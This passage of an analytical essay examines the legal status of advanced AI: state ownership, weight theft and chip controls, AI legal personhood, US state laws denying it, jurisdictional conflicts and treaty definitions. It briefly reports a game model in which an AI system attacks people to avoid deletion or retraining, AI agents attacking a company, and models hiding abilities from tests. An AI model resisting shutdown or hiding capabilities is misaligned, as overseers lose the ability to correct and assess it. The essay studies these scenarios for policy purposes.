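The main objection to state ownership is that it would give the most powerful AI to a government that already controls soldiers, police and courts. Governments have usually needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. A government with obedient AI agents might not need them. The Pentagon dispute supports this objection to some extent. Anthropic ruled out using its model for surveillance of citizens or for weapons without human control, and no company could have refused those uses if the state had owned the model.

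Aschenbrenner replies that private control would be worse. Voters can remove a president and courts can overrule one, but neither has the same power over a company's chief executive. This argument is persuasive about the formal rules in a healthy democracy. It is less persuasive about a secret project, because voters and judges cannot check what they do not know about, and these checks do not protect people who live under a dictatorship.

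The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 divided power in ways that an AI law could copy. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the bombs and gave them to the armed forces only when the president ordered it. It also needed the president's consent each year to make weapons. For AI, a civilian agency could keep the weights and run the model itself, giving the army only the answers to approved requests. If the army had a copy of the weights, it could run the model without the agency's approval.

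The Commission also had a conflict of interest. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics thought it favoured promotion. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate body, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A state that owned the leading AI systems would have the same conflict, and military rivalry would give it another reason to overlook a failed test.

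International custody would make it harder for one government to misuse a system. But a world monopoly like MAGIC would have no competitor to expose its mistakes, and people could not escape its decisions by moving to another country. A jointly owned body with several national sites, each holding a veto over major uses, would be slower and safer in this respect, but someone could steal the weights from more places.

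### Copies of the weights

Nuclear controls work partly because plutonium is scarce and hard to make, and because accountants can detect a theft from the missing material. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so a state that seized the weights could never be sure that it held the only copy. The 400-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier would take up about 800 gigabytes in a common format, which fits on a portable drive.

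Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, replies that governments should control the hardware. Software crosses borders easily, but large amounts of computing power are "like enriched uranium, a very scarce, expensive and hard-to-produce resource". Chips could even be easier to control than uranium, because manufacturers can build security features into them. A chip could stop working outside an approved location, connect only to approved chips or run only until its licence expired. Whoever issued the licences could switch off a model by refusing to renew them.

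The reply works much better for harms that require scale than for harms that one copy could cause. Someone who stole a model but had only a few chips could not replace a workforce of millions or train a successor. But the example model fits in the memory of ten or twelve H100 chips, fewer than the MIRI draft's limit of 16, and developers can compress a model to fit on fewer still. A group that wanted help with a pathogen might need only the stolen copy and those chips.

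State or international ownership would have to begin before the weights leaked or a developer published them, as the Baruch Plan was meant to come before the Soviet bomb. After a leak or publication, a government could still limit how many copies ran at once by controlling chips and data centres. That control would weaken as chips improved and models needed fewer of them, and the chips people already own would lack the security features that Aguirre describes.

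## Legal personhood

Licences, state ownership and international custody all treat an AI system as property. Legal personhood would make the system a legal person, which is anyone or anything that holds rights or duties in law. Human beings are natural persons. The law also creates artificial persons, such as companies and charities, so that a group of people can own property or go to court under one name.

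Legal personhood is separate from consciousness and from deserving moral concern. For example, companies are legal persons even though they feel nothing, and dogs can suffer but are legally property. The blog post *Personhood for digital minds is good* (Harsimony, 2026) makes this distinction and proposes giving AI systems economic rights and liability but, for now, no vote. A system's possible interests could be a reason to give it rights, but lawmakers could also give rights to a system that feels nothing or refuse them to one that suffers.

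### Persons that people buy and sell

Legal personhood alone does not take a thing out of commerce. A company is a legal person that owns property, makes contracts, sues and pays its own debts, but investors can trade its shares, and anyone who buys them all can merge the company into another or close it down. A legislature could likewise let an AI system hold a bank account and be liable for its own debts while investors traded shares in it.

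Ships are another example, since a ship can be a defendant and still be bought and sold. In maritime law a claimant can sue the ship itself, because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that if nobody comes to court to defend the ship, the court can have it sold to pay the claim.

Whether an AI system could remain a commercial product would depend on which rights it received:

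- **A right not to be owned.** Nobody could sell the system or auction it in a bankruptcy. This right would take it out of ordinary trade completely.
- **A right to refuse work.** The developer could no longer promise customers that the system would answer them. The system might still sell its own services, as a lawyer does, so it would become a seller instead of a product.
- **A right not to be deleted or retrained.** The developer could keep selling access but would need the system's consent to change it, even if a regulator had ordered the change.
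- **A right to keep its earnings.** The developer would lose the income from sales, though it could charge the system for computing power.

Giving an AI the power to make contracts would not end ownership of it. Roman slaves remained property even when their owners let them trade with a fund called the *peculium*, as owners often did. People who dealt with such a slave could claim against the owner up to the fund's value.

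Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as the legal person. The same weights may serve millions of conversations at once, so the person could be the weights, each running copy, or a long-running agent with its own memory. Leibo and colleagues write about long-running agents because people can form lasting relationships with them and hold them to account.

### Rights as a safety measure

The most detailed case for AI rights is about protecting people. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people would be safer if advanced AI systems could make contracts, hold property and sue those who damage them. Their argument does not depend on whether the systems are conscious. It has four premises:

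1. Some AI systems will have goals that people do not share, will plan around what people are likely to do, and will be strong enough to threaten humanity but too weak to defeat it cheaply.
2. Without rights, such a system has little to lose from a conflict, because its owner may delete or retrain it at any time.
3. Rights to contract, hold property and sue would give it something to lose, because it could get what it wants through trade.
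4. People will continue to have something that it wants to buy.

Salib and Goldstein use a game to model how people and an AI system would interact if the system had no rights. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and an attack by people includes shutting the system down or retraining it. The payoff numbers are illustrative.

| | The AI leaves people alone | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
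| **People leave the AI alone** | 3,000 each | People 0, AI 5,000 |
| **People attack** | People 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by staying peaceful. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects the worst.

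A peace treaty between the two sides would not be enough, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Courts can, however, enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than a successful attack would bring. Peace then becomes the best choice for each side as long as it expects the other to keep trading. If either side expects an attack, striking first is still better. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights early would help reassure the AI.

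### How well the premises hold

Whether a system without rights has little to lose depends on how far its goals differ from its owner's. A system whose goals mostly match its owner's already gains a good deal from being left running. Owners can also make promises without any change in the law. In November 2025 Anthropic said it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. No model could enforce that promise in court, so a suspicious one might put little trust in it.

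Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation better. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The model therefore shows how rights could prevent a conflict if the payoffs are roughly right, but it is not evidence for those payoffs.

If later gains count for less than present ones, more trades may not make trading better than attacking, although they say it generally would. Suppose the first trade is worth 3 and each later trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before. Even an endless series then adds up to only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, while attacking is worth 5,000. For trading to be better, the loss from one trade to the next must stay below 0.06%. Larger trades would solve the problem, and very frequent ones might, because little value would be lost between them. The model also works only if the future is open-ended, because if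 both sides knew which trade was the last, each would have a reason to attack just before it.

At first, people could offer AI systems computers, since people own all of them. Later, they might have to sell their labor to systems that do every job better. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to explain why those systems might still hire people. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. An AI short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing time for something it valued more.

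This works only if the AI is short of something that people do not need to stay alive. Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI short of electricity would do better to take it for itself. Their fourth premise is therefore a guess about which resource will be scarce, and it could become false even if the legal rights stayed the same.

Rights could also delay a conflict until the AI was strong enough to win it easily. A system that could own property might buy chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would forbid such purchases, require the system to record how it uses computing power, and deny it rights to privacy, to copy itself or to improve itself. These restrictions seem essential to their proposal, but they would be hard to enforce against a system that planned well and could pay people to help it.

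One reply to the fear of granting AI systems rights too early is that people would unite to override those rights if an AI did something terrible. This reply weakens the rest of the argument for granting rights, because if all AI systems could lose their rights when one was violent, a peaceful system would have less reason to rely on its own.

A simpler right not to be deleted would not be enough, on their account, because it takes value from people without creating any. In the game, the AI will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people will agree only if they keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. A division can satisfy both sides when a successful attack is worth 5,000, but not when it is worth 3,999, even though the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Trade avoids this problem because it increases the total to be divided.

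The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would end ordinary ownership of any system that had them, since an owner could no longer take its earnings or delete it at will. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights no later than when the first system became strong enough to threaten people, and they admit that this moment will be hard to recognise. Developers would have a reason to deny that the moment had come, as they would under a law that took AGI off the market.

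### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes imposing legal duties directly on AI agents and having developers train them to obey a broad range of existing laws. Today's agents can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts. But the law addresses people and companies, and a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI compares telling AI to follow the law with telling cows to do so. A court therefore normally cannot say whether an agent broke the law.

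Their solution is to make agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. Under the broad definition of a legal person, such an agent would already be a very limited kind of person, though supporters of the idea avoid the word "person". Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spain's entities without legal personality. One example is an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted, which can owe tax although it is not a person. However, an inheritance contains assets that can be used to pay the tax, and an AI agent may have none.

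Salib and Goldstein would object that legal duties cannot deter an AI that has nothing to lose. The objection matters less here because O'Keefe and colleagues rely more on training than on fear of punishment. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether developers can train an agent to obey the law even when disobedience would serve its goals. If they can, the agent does not need property, and developers can keep selling it. But legal duties will not restrain the agent if its training fails in a way that tests do not reveal.

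### Rights and duties chosen for each purpose

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, reject the choice between full personhood and none. They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can combine differently for each purpose. For example, a society might let an AI agent make contracts and make it subject to penalties without letting it vote.

Their main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it later causes harm, the victims may find nobody to sue. A court could act against the agent itself, as it can against a ship, by seizing the money that pays for its servers or ordering its software stopped. The agent would need a stable identity, such as an entry in a public register, so that the court could be sure it had the right one.

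Personhood can also protect something that people value. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognising it as an ancestor of the local Māori people. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that comes to feel a similar duty to an AI trained on a grandmother's diaries and messages. They also warn that companies could design AI companions to exploit such feelings, so strong public support for a system's rights might partly result from its maker's marketing.

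This approach suits the question of commercial status well because it allows two similar systems to have different statuses. A company could sell one as a product, while the other operated without an owner and was liable for its own debts. The drawback is uncertainty, since customers and courts would have to check which rights and duties each system had.

### A person with no money

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. *Of, For, and By the People* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) called such legislation "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome", and argued that the difficulty of holding electronic persons to account outweighed the uncertain moral interests that personhood might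 protect.

The main danger of making an AI system a legal person is that this could shield its developer from liability. Suppose a company registers a trading agent as a legal person and gives it $1 million, and the agent then causes $50 million in losses. If only the agent is liable, the victims recover 2% of their losses, and the company loses no more than it put in. Shavell's judgment-proof parties usually just happen to be too poor to pay for the harm they cause, but a developer could create one deliberately.

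Lawmakers could address this by requiring the agent to hold enough assets or insurance, or by keeping its maker liable as well. These are good solutions, but personhood adds little to them. Car owners have to carry insurance, for example, even though cars are not legal persons. Personhood would help victims mainly when an agent has no owner they can find. Such an agent might never register or buy insurance, so the law would probably have to forbid cloud companies from hosting unregistered agents.

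More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the European idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. In October 2020 Parliament itself said that giving AI systems legal personality was unnecessary, because harm from them nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive accordingly place their duties on people and organisations.

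### State laws that deny AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out personhood in advance. In June 2026 The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine state legislatures that had introduced or passed measures against AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. Three had enacted laws by 2024:

- **Idaho (2022).** "Environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood", according to the text in *Idaho Legislation*. The law preserves the status of companies and other bodies that the state recognised before 1 July 2022.
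- **North Dakota (2023).** The state excluded AI from its legal definition of a person.
- **Utah (2024).** A government body "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, among other things.

Oklahoma's House passed another bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" and mentioned people who were trying to marry AI companions, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Tennessee's legislature passed SB 837 in April. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that it was awaiting the governor's signature on 26 April, and The Regulatory Review still listed a Tennessee bill as pending in late June. SB 837 excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person". A company is a legal person without being a natural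 person, so that wording alone would not rule out legal personhood for AI.

The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law and bar them from being persons or spouses. An Ohio bill would also declare AI "nonsentient" and deny it personhood, according to Pluribus News' *States want to clarify*. Legislators can decide a system's legal status, but not whether it feels anything. A lack of feeling would also not be a sufficient reason to deny it personhood, since the same states recognise companies as persons. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an essay based on legislative records and conversations with state representatives, finds that the states use genetics as the test, which companies would also fail.

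The Regulatory Review calls the laws premature and too categorical, and says they close the question permanently, but they are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal. For now they keep AI systems as property, so developers can continue to sell them. They also block Salib and Goldstein's plan and probably the ship-like status for agents without owners. They would allow duties without rights only if a court decided that something with only duties is not a person.

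The laws may also allow an indirect route. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that lets software make its decisions, and then withdraw. The company would be the legal person, and the software would in effect control the company's property and contracts. The plan might fail in the many states that dissolve a company after 90 days without members, but keeping a human member who never interfered would avoid that rule.

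## How differing definitions cause disputes between jurisdictions

An AI system that is property in Idaho could be a legal person in another country. Governments can also disagree about whether a system is a product, a weapon or a prohibited object. A model that runs in one country and serves customers in another may be subject to several of these classifications at once.

### One model under three laws

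Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas, runs it on servers in Ireland and sells access to a bank in South Korea. The US government designates the model as a controlled weapon. Ireland applies EU law, which treats the model as an ordinary product with some extra duties. South Korea bans artificial superintelligence and rules that the model meets its definition. The American and Korean decisions are hypothetical. South Korea has no such ban, and the United States no longer has a general licensing rule for model weights.

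Each government controls a different part of the business:

- **The United States controls the developer.** Moving the weights from Texas to Ireland is an export. American export law generally continues to cover a controlled item abroad, so the Irish host would also need permission to send the weights elsewhere. The government can restrict remote access too, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.
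- **Ireland controls the servers.** The AI Act applies to a foreign company that supplies a system in the Union, or whose system produces output that people use there. If the Irish servers answer only Korean customers, the Act may not apply. It would apply once the company also sold access to a firm in Dublin.
- **South Korea controls the customer.** Its AI Basic Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and a ban would probably reach as far. Officials might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no Korean assets, but they could block its payments or prosecute the bank.

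When a developer sells hosted access to a model, the developer, the server and the customer may each be in a different country. Any of the three governments can block the sale and none can force it to go ahead, so the strictest legal status tends to prevail. When the model's weights are published, the most lenient status tends to prevail, because people in other countries can download a copy from any country that allows publication.

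The governments could also give the Irish host conflicting orders. South Korea might order the destruction of every copy while the United States demanded that the host keep the weights secure. Irish courts normally refuse to enforce another country's criminal penalties, so the Korean order would have little force in Ireland. The EU could also forbid the host to obey the United States. In 1996 it barred European companies from complying with certain US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. If it treated American AI controls the same way, the host could not obey both European and American law when those controls required it to cut off a customer.

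The Fable 5 case already involved a conflict between treating a model as a product and treating it as a controlled item. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic objected to the recall of a commercial model, while the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that some things were "simply more important than revenue cycles".

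### Contracts that become illegal to perform

Suppose the Korean bank has paid $12 million for a year's access and the ban takes effect after four months. A court may have to decide whether the company can stop the service and who loses the remaining $8 million. American courts generally excuse a party if a government order, domestic or foreign, makes performance impracticable and the party did not accept that risk. The company would then normally have to repay the $8 million. Many service contracts avoid the question by letting the seller suspend access when the law requires it.

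Under English common law, which Irish courts often follow, the result may depend on where the company performs the contract. In *Ralli Brothers* (1920), an English court refused to order payment in Spain of a shipping charge above the Spanish legal maximum. If the AI company performs its contract in Seoul, where the bank receives the answers, the ban makes performance illegal. If it performs in Ireland, where the computers produce the answers, performance is still legal, and the company might breach the contract by cutting the bank off. A Korean court would probably apply the ban in either case.

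Some customers may not know that they use the model. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that export controls can apply to software that automatically passes requests to a restricted model. A Korean hospital could therefore break the law by using an appointment system whose supplier had switched to a restricted model.

### Trade law

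The EU might complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the Korean ban or the American controls. The WTO has separate agreements for goods and services. A model built into a robot is traded as part of a good, while access to a hosted model is probably a service. Countries promise to open only the service sectors they have listed, and many of those lists date from the 1990s, so lawyers could disagree about whether "data processing" includes a modern AI model.

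If the Korean list covered the model, the ban might break South Korea's promise. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that American bans on online gambling amounted to a quota of zero in a sector the United States had agreed to open. South Korea could reply that its ban was necessary to protect human life, a defence the services agreement allows. It would be stronger if the ban applied equally to Korean developers.

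The United States would more likely rely on national security. Both agreements let a country take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in listed situations. The list for services covers only supplies for armed forces, nuclear materials, and war or another emergency in international relations, while the list for goods also includes the arms trade. Calling the model a weapon would therefore help the American case if the model were a good. For a bank's hosted access, the United States would probably have to show an emergency.

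Governments also disagree about who decides whether the security exception applies. The United States says that each country judges for itself. In 2019, a WTO panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia held that it could check whether one of the situations listed in the exception existed. In 2022, other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had blocked their appointment, so the rulings never became binding. A country that won a case over an AI model could also be left without a binding ruling.

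### Military systems and product safety

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because EU countries keep responsibility for their own security. South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar exclusion. A system that a company sells to both armies and hospitals stays under the AI Act because it is not supplied exclusively for military or security purposes. Since the exclusion depends on purpose, the American designation in the example would not remove the model from the AI Act as long as civilians in the EU could buy access.

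If an EU government reserved the system for its own armed forces, however, the Act's safety rules would no longer apply. A system that officials thought too dangerous for civilians could have fewer legal safeguards than a hiring tool, unless the defence ministry had rules of its own. The exclusion refers to AI systems but not to general-purpose models, so lawyers could dispute whether the developer of the underlying model kept its separate duties. A law that takes a system out of ordinary trade should therefore specify which safety rules continue to apply.

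### State laws and federal pre-emption

American states can also give the same model different statuses. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in small pens, even if the farm was in another state. A state might similarly ban a model that neighbouring states allowed to be sold as a product, provided that it treated local and outside developers alike. Congress can settle such conflicts through pre-emption, in which a valid federal law overrides state law. No single body has this power over the United States, Ireland and South Korea.

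Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law that would pre-empt them. The president cannot override state statutes by himself, so these laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

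The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it, would stop states from adding their own approval rules for catastrophic risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is now rewriting the bill to pre-empt only less stringent state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. The federal rules would then be a minimum. For example, if Trahan kept the original bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, it would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could probably set a deadline of 24 hours.

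Comparing the stringency of two laws is harder when they define their subject differently. Suppose a state requires a short report on every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, while federal law requires an audit above 10^26. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the state law is stricter because federal law requires nothing. For one that used 2 × 10^26, the federal law is stricter. A court that compared the laws model by model would keep part of the state law, while a court that compared them as a whole might keep all of it or none.

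More such conflicts are likely. Democrats gained six governorships in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues think states may act faster than Congress.

### The official meaning of "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. The order, which Hindustan Times printed in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, uses an existing statute's definition of AI. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* cover any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, so the official American term "super intelligence" includes spam filters.

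The new term "Super Intelligence" can confuse readers because researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses people, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out. An article by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, uses "SI leaders" for the heads of AI companies, then quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari's call to "ban artificial superintelligence". A reader who took the terms as equivalent would think she wanted to ban even ordinary AI such as spam filters. Courts would be less likely to make this mistake with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because the bill has its own definition.

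The order does not change any statute or impose duties on private companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). But it gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a statutory definition of "super intelligence". No proposal is known to have become public by early December. The law firm notes that if Congress adopted a new definition, it could change which products existing laws cover. If "super intelligence" replaced "artificial intelligence" in a law on automated hiring and meant only the most capable systems, that law would no longer cover many simple hiring tools.

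In late November Trump said the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, but he did not say for whom (IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*). If he meant in companies' reports to investors, a business that sells spam filters might have to call them "super intelligence".

### The US–China talks

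After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both countries had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump said Xi seemed to like it. NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* reports that China did not confirm this. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that Beijing respected the American choice of term (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026). Two days later another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

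The name probably matters less than the disagreement over what the talks are for. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Guo says China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

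The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the White House did not define an incident. Stan reports that American negotiators had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. OpenAI's agents attacked an American company, so officials might have treated that attack as a domestic crime and not reported it to Beijing. If "incident" included any loss of control over AI agents, they would have had to report it.

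US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would advance at a meeting in Shenzhen later that month. He expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government is known to have published an account of such an exchange.

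On 20 November, after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. In the interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, his wording changed from "any military decisions that SI makes" to "major military actions", and later to launching a "major military operation".

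These phrases would cover very different systems. A warship's automatic defences may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. If people must take part in "any" military decision, a captain might have to approve each shot. If the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, the defences could probably fire by themselves. "Involved" is also unclear, because a captain who switched the system on that morning was involved in some sense. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing.

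### A treaty on "super intelligence"

A treaty that used the term without defining it could cover almost all AI or almost none of what exists today. The table applies three readings to a simple program, a current model and a possible future system.

| Reading of "super intelligence" | Spam filter | GPT-6 Astra | AI that exceeds people in most domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official US usage since September 2026 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
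| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | Not covered | Disputed | Covered |
| Exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |

A ban would be absurd under the broad official American definition because it would prohibit spam filters. Under the strictest definition, it would probably leave every current model on sale. A duty to exchange information about accidents could work under the broad definition, though officials would have to exclude trivial cases. Two governments might sign the same text, each assuming that its own definition applied.

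Translation could cause another dispute. Governments usually give each official language version of a treaty equal authority. If the Chinese text used the normal Chinese word for artificial intelligence and the English text used "super intelligence", the two would mean the same thing under the present American definition. But if a later president or Congress replaced that definition, China could argue that the treaty still covered all AI, while the United States argued that it covered only the most advanced systems. The drafters could prevent this by defining the term in the treaty.

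### Why governments would disagree about stages

Even with a precise definition, governments would still have to agree whether a particular system met it. To find out whether a model can break into a power grid, testers need the model, its best harness and a realistic copy of the grid's network. The developer wants to keep the model and harness secret, and the copy could show a rival where the grid is weak. An intelligence agency may also refuse to share its test questions, because they reveal which attacks it knows about. Similar fears about inspection hurt the Baruch Plan.

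A government, like a company under a strict law, may gain by denying that a system has reached a particular stage. Admitting it could bring international limits, alarm rivals and help spies choose which laboratory to target. A government might also exaggerate its progress, as the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did in the late 1950s when he boasted of long-range missiles. His country had only a handful, and the United States built more of its own. A country that is behind also has a reason to accuse the one ahead of having reached the stage, so neither a declaration nor an accusation is good evidence by itself.

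Test results also go out of date faster than governments make treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, as assumed earlier, it would fall roughly a hundredfold in that time. Scores on a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3 can rise even faster, so a test could stop being useful before negotiators had agreed on the pass mark.

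### How arms control counts materials

Arms control avoids some of these problems by counting physical things. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb, allowing for losses in production. Inspectors check a plant's records with a simple sum:

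M = B + R − S − E

B is the amount of plutonium at the start of the period, R the amount received, S the amount shipped out, E the amount left at the end and M the amount missing. If a plant starts with 200 kg, receives 50 kg, ships 40 kg and ends with 207 kg, then 3 kg is missing. That is less than a significant quantity, but inspectors would still look for an explanation.

The method has limits even for plutonium. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year with a measurement error of 1%, its records could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras, seals and surprise visits. For AI, inspectors could count chips, as several treaty proposals suggest, but the count would show only how much training a country could do.

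The Chemical Weapons Convention depends less on quantity. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by their danger and their ordinary uses. Schedule 1 contains substances such as sarin that have few peaceful uses, and each country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as research. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War but is now used in factories to make plastics. Companies may make large amounts but must declare them. The convention also bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, even if it is unlisted.

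This is a good model for assigning legal status to AI abilities because it recognises different degrees of danger and allows for peaceful use. It is harder to enforce for software, however. A laboratory can identify sarin from a sample, but a model that fails a test may lack the ability, have been tested with a poor harness, or have learned to hide what it can do.

### Shared tests and recognition of results

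Governments could start with a shared list of dangerous abilities, like the lists proposed for national laws, without agreeing on what "superintelligence" means. The list would need a quick update procedure. Countries added the Novichok nerve agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules only in 2019, a year after someone used one in Salisbury, England. A general rule against deliberately developing unlisted abilities for mass harm could cover some of the gaps, as the convention's ban on chemicals intended as weapons does for unlisted chemicals.

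Joint testing could make the results more credible. In a 2024 trial by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members include the United States, the EU and South Korea but not China, several government institutes tested the same model. They found that apparently small differences in method could affect the scores, so governments testing jointly would need to use the same test harness as well as the same questions.

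Rivals could limit what they reveal by keeping the model on the host country's computers. Visiting testers would bring sealed questions, and both sides would be told only whether the model passed. The host could also supply a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the code, and nobody could use the code to reconstruct the weights. Inspectors could later check that a data centre was running the model they had tested. This would make cheating harder, but inspectors still could not rule out a stronger model elsewhere, and the host might learn the questions by recording the test.

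An international scientific panel could explain the evidence and help countries choose tests. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel publishes assessments but cannot designate a system. Its independence could help smaller countries that have no testing institute. A yearly report would be too slow to settle whether a model may go on sale next week, and the panel can assess only the evidence that developers and governments share.

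Governments could also recognise one another's designations. In the most practical version, they would share test results and each choose the model's legal status. The EU and the United States already do something similar with medicines. Each accepts many of the other's factory inspections but decides for itself which drugs to approve. In the three-country example, Ireland and the United States could accept a South Korean finding that the model can break into well-defended networks. South Korea might still ban the model, the United States control it and Ireland allow it for security teams. The company would face one set of tests instead of three, but would still have to obey all three countries' laws.

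Accepting another country's safety clearance is riskier than accepting its finding that a model is dangerous. If every country accepted every clearance, developers would go to the least careful tester. But a government could also block a foreign model to protect its own developers if every country had to restrict any model that one country found dangerous. Countries could reduce that risk by treating a foreign finding as grounds for a short suspension, perhaps 30 days, while they examine the evidence and repeat the test.
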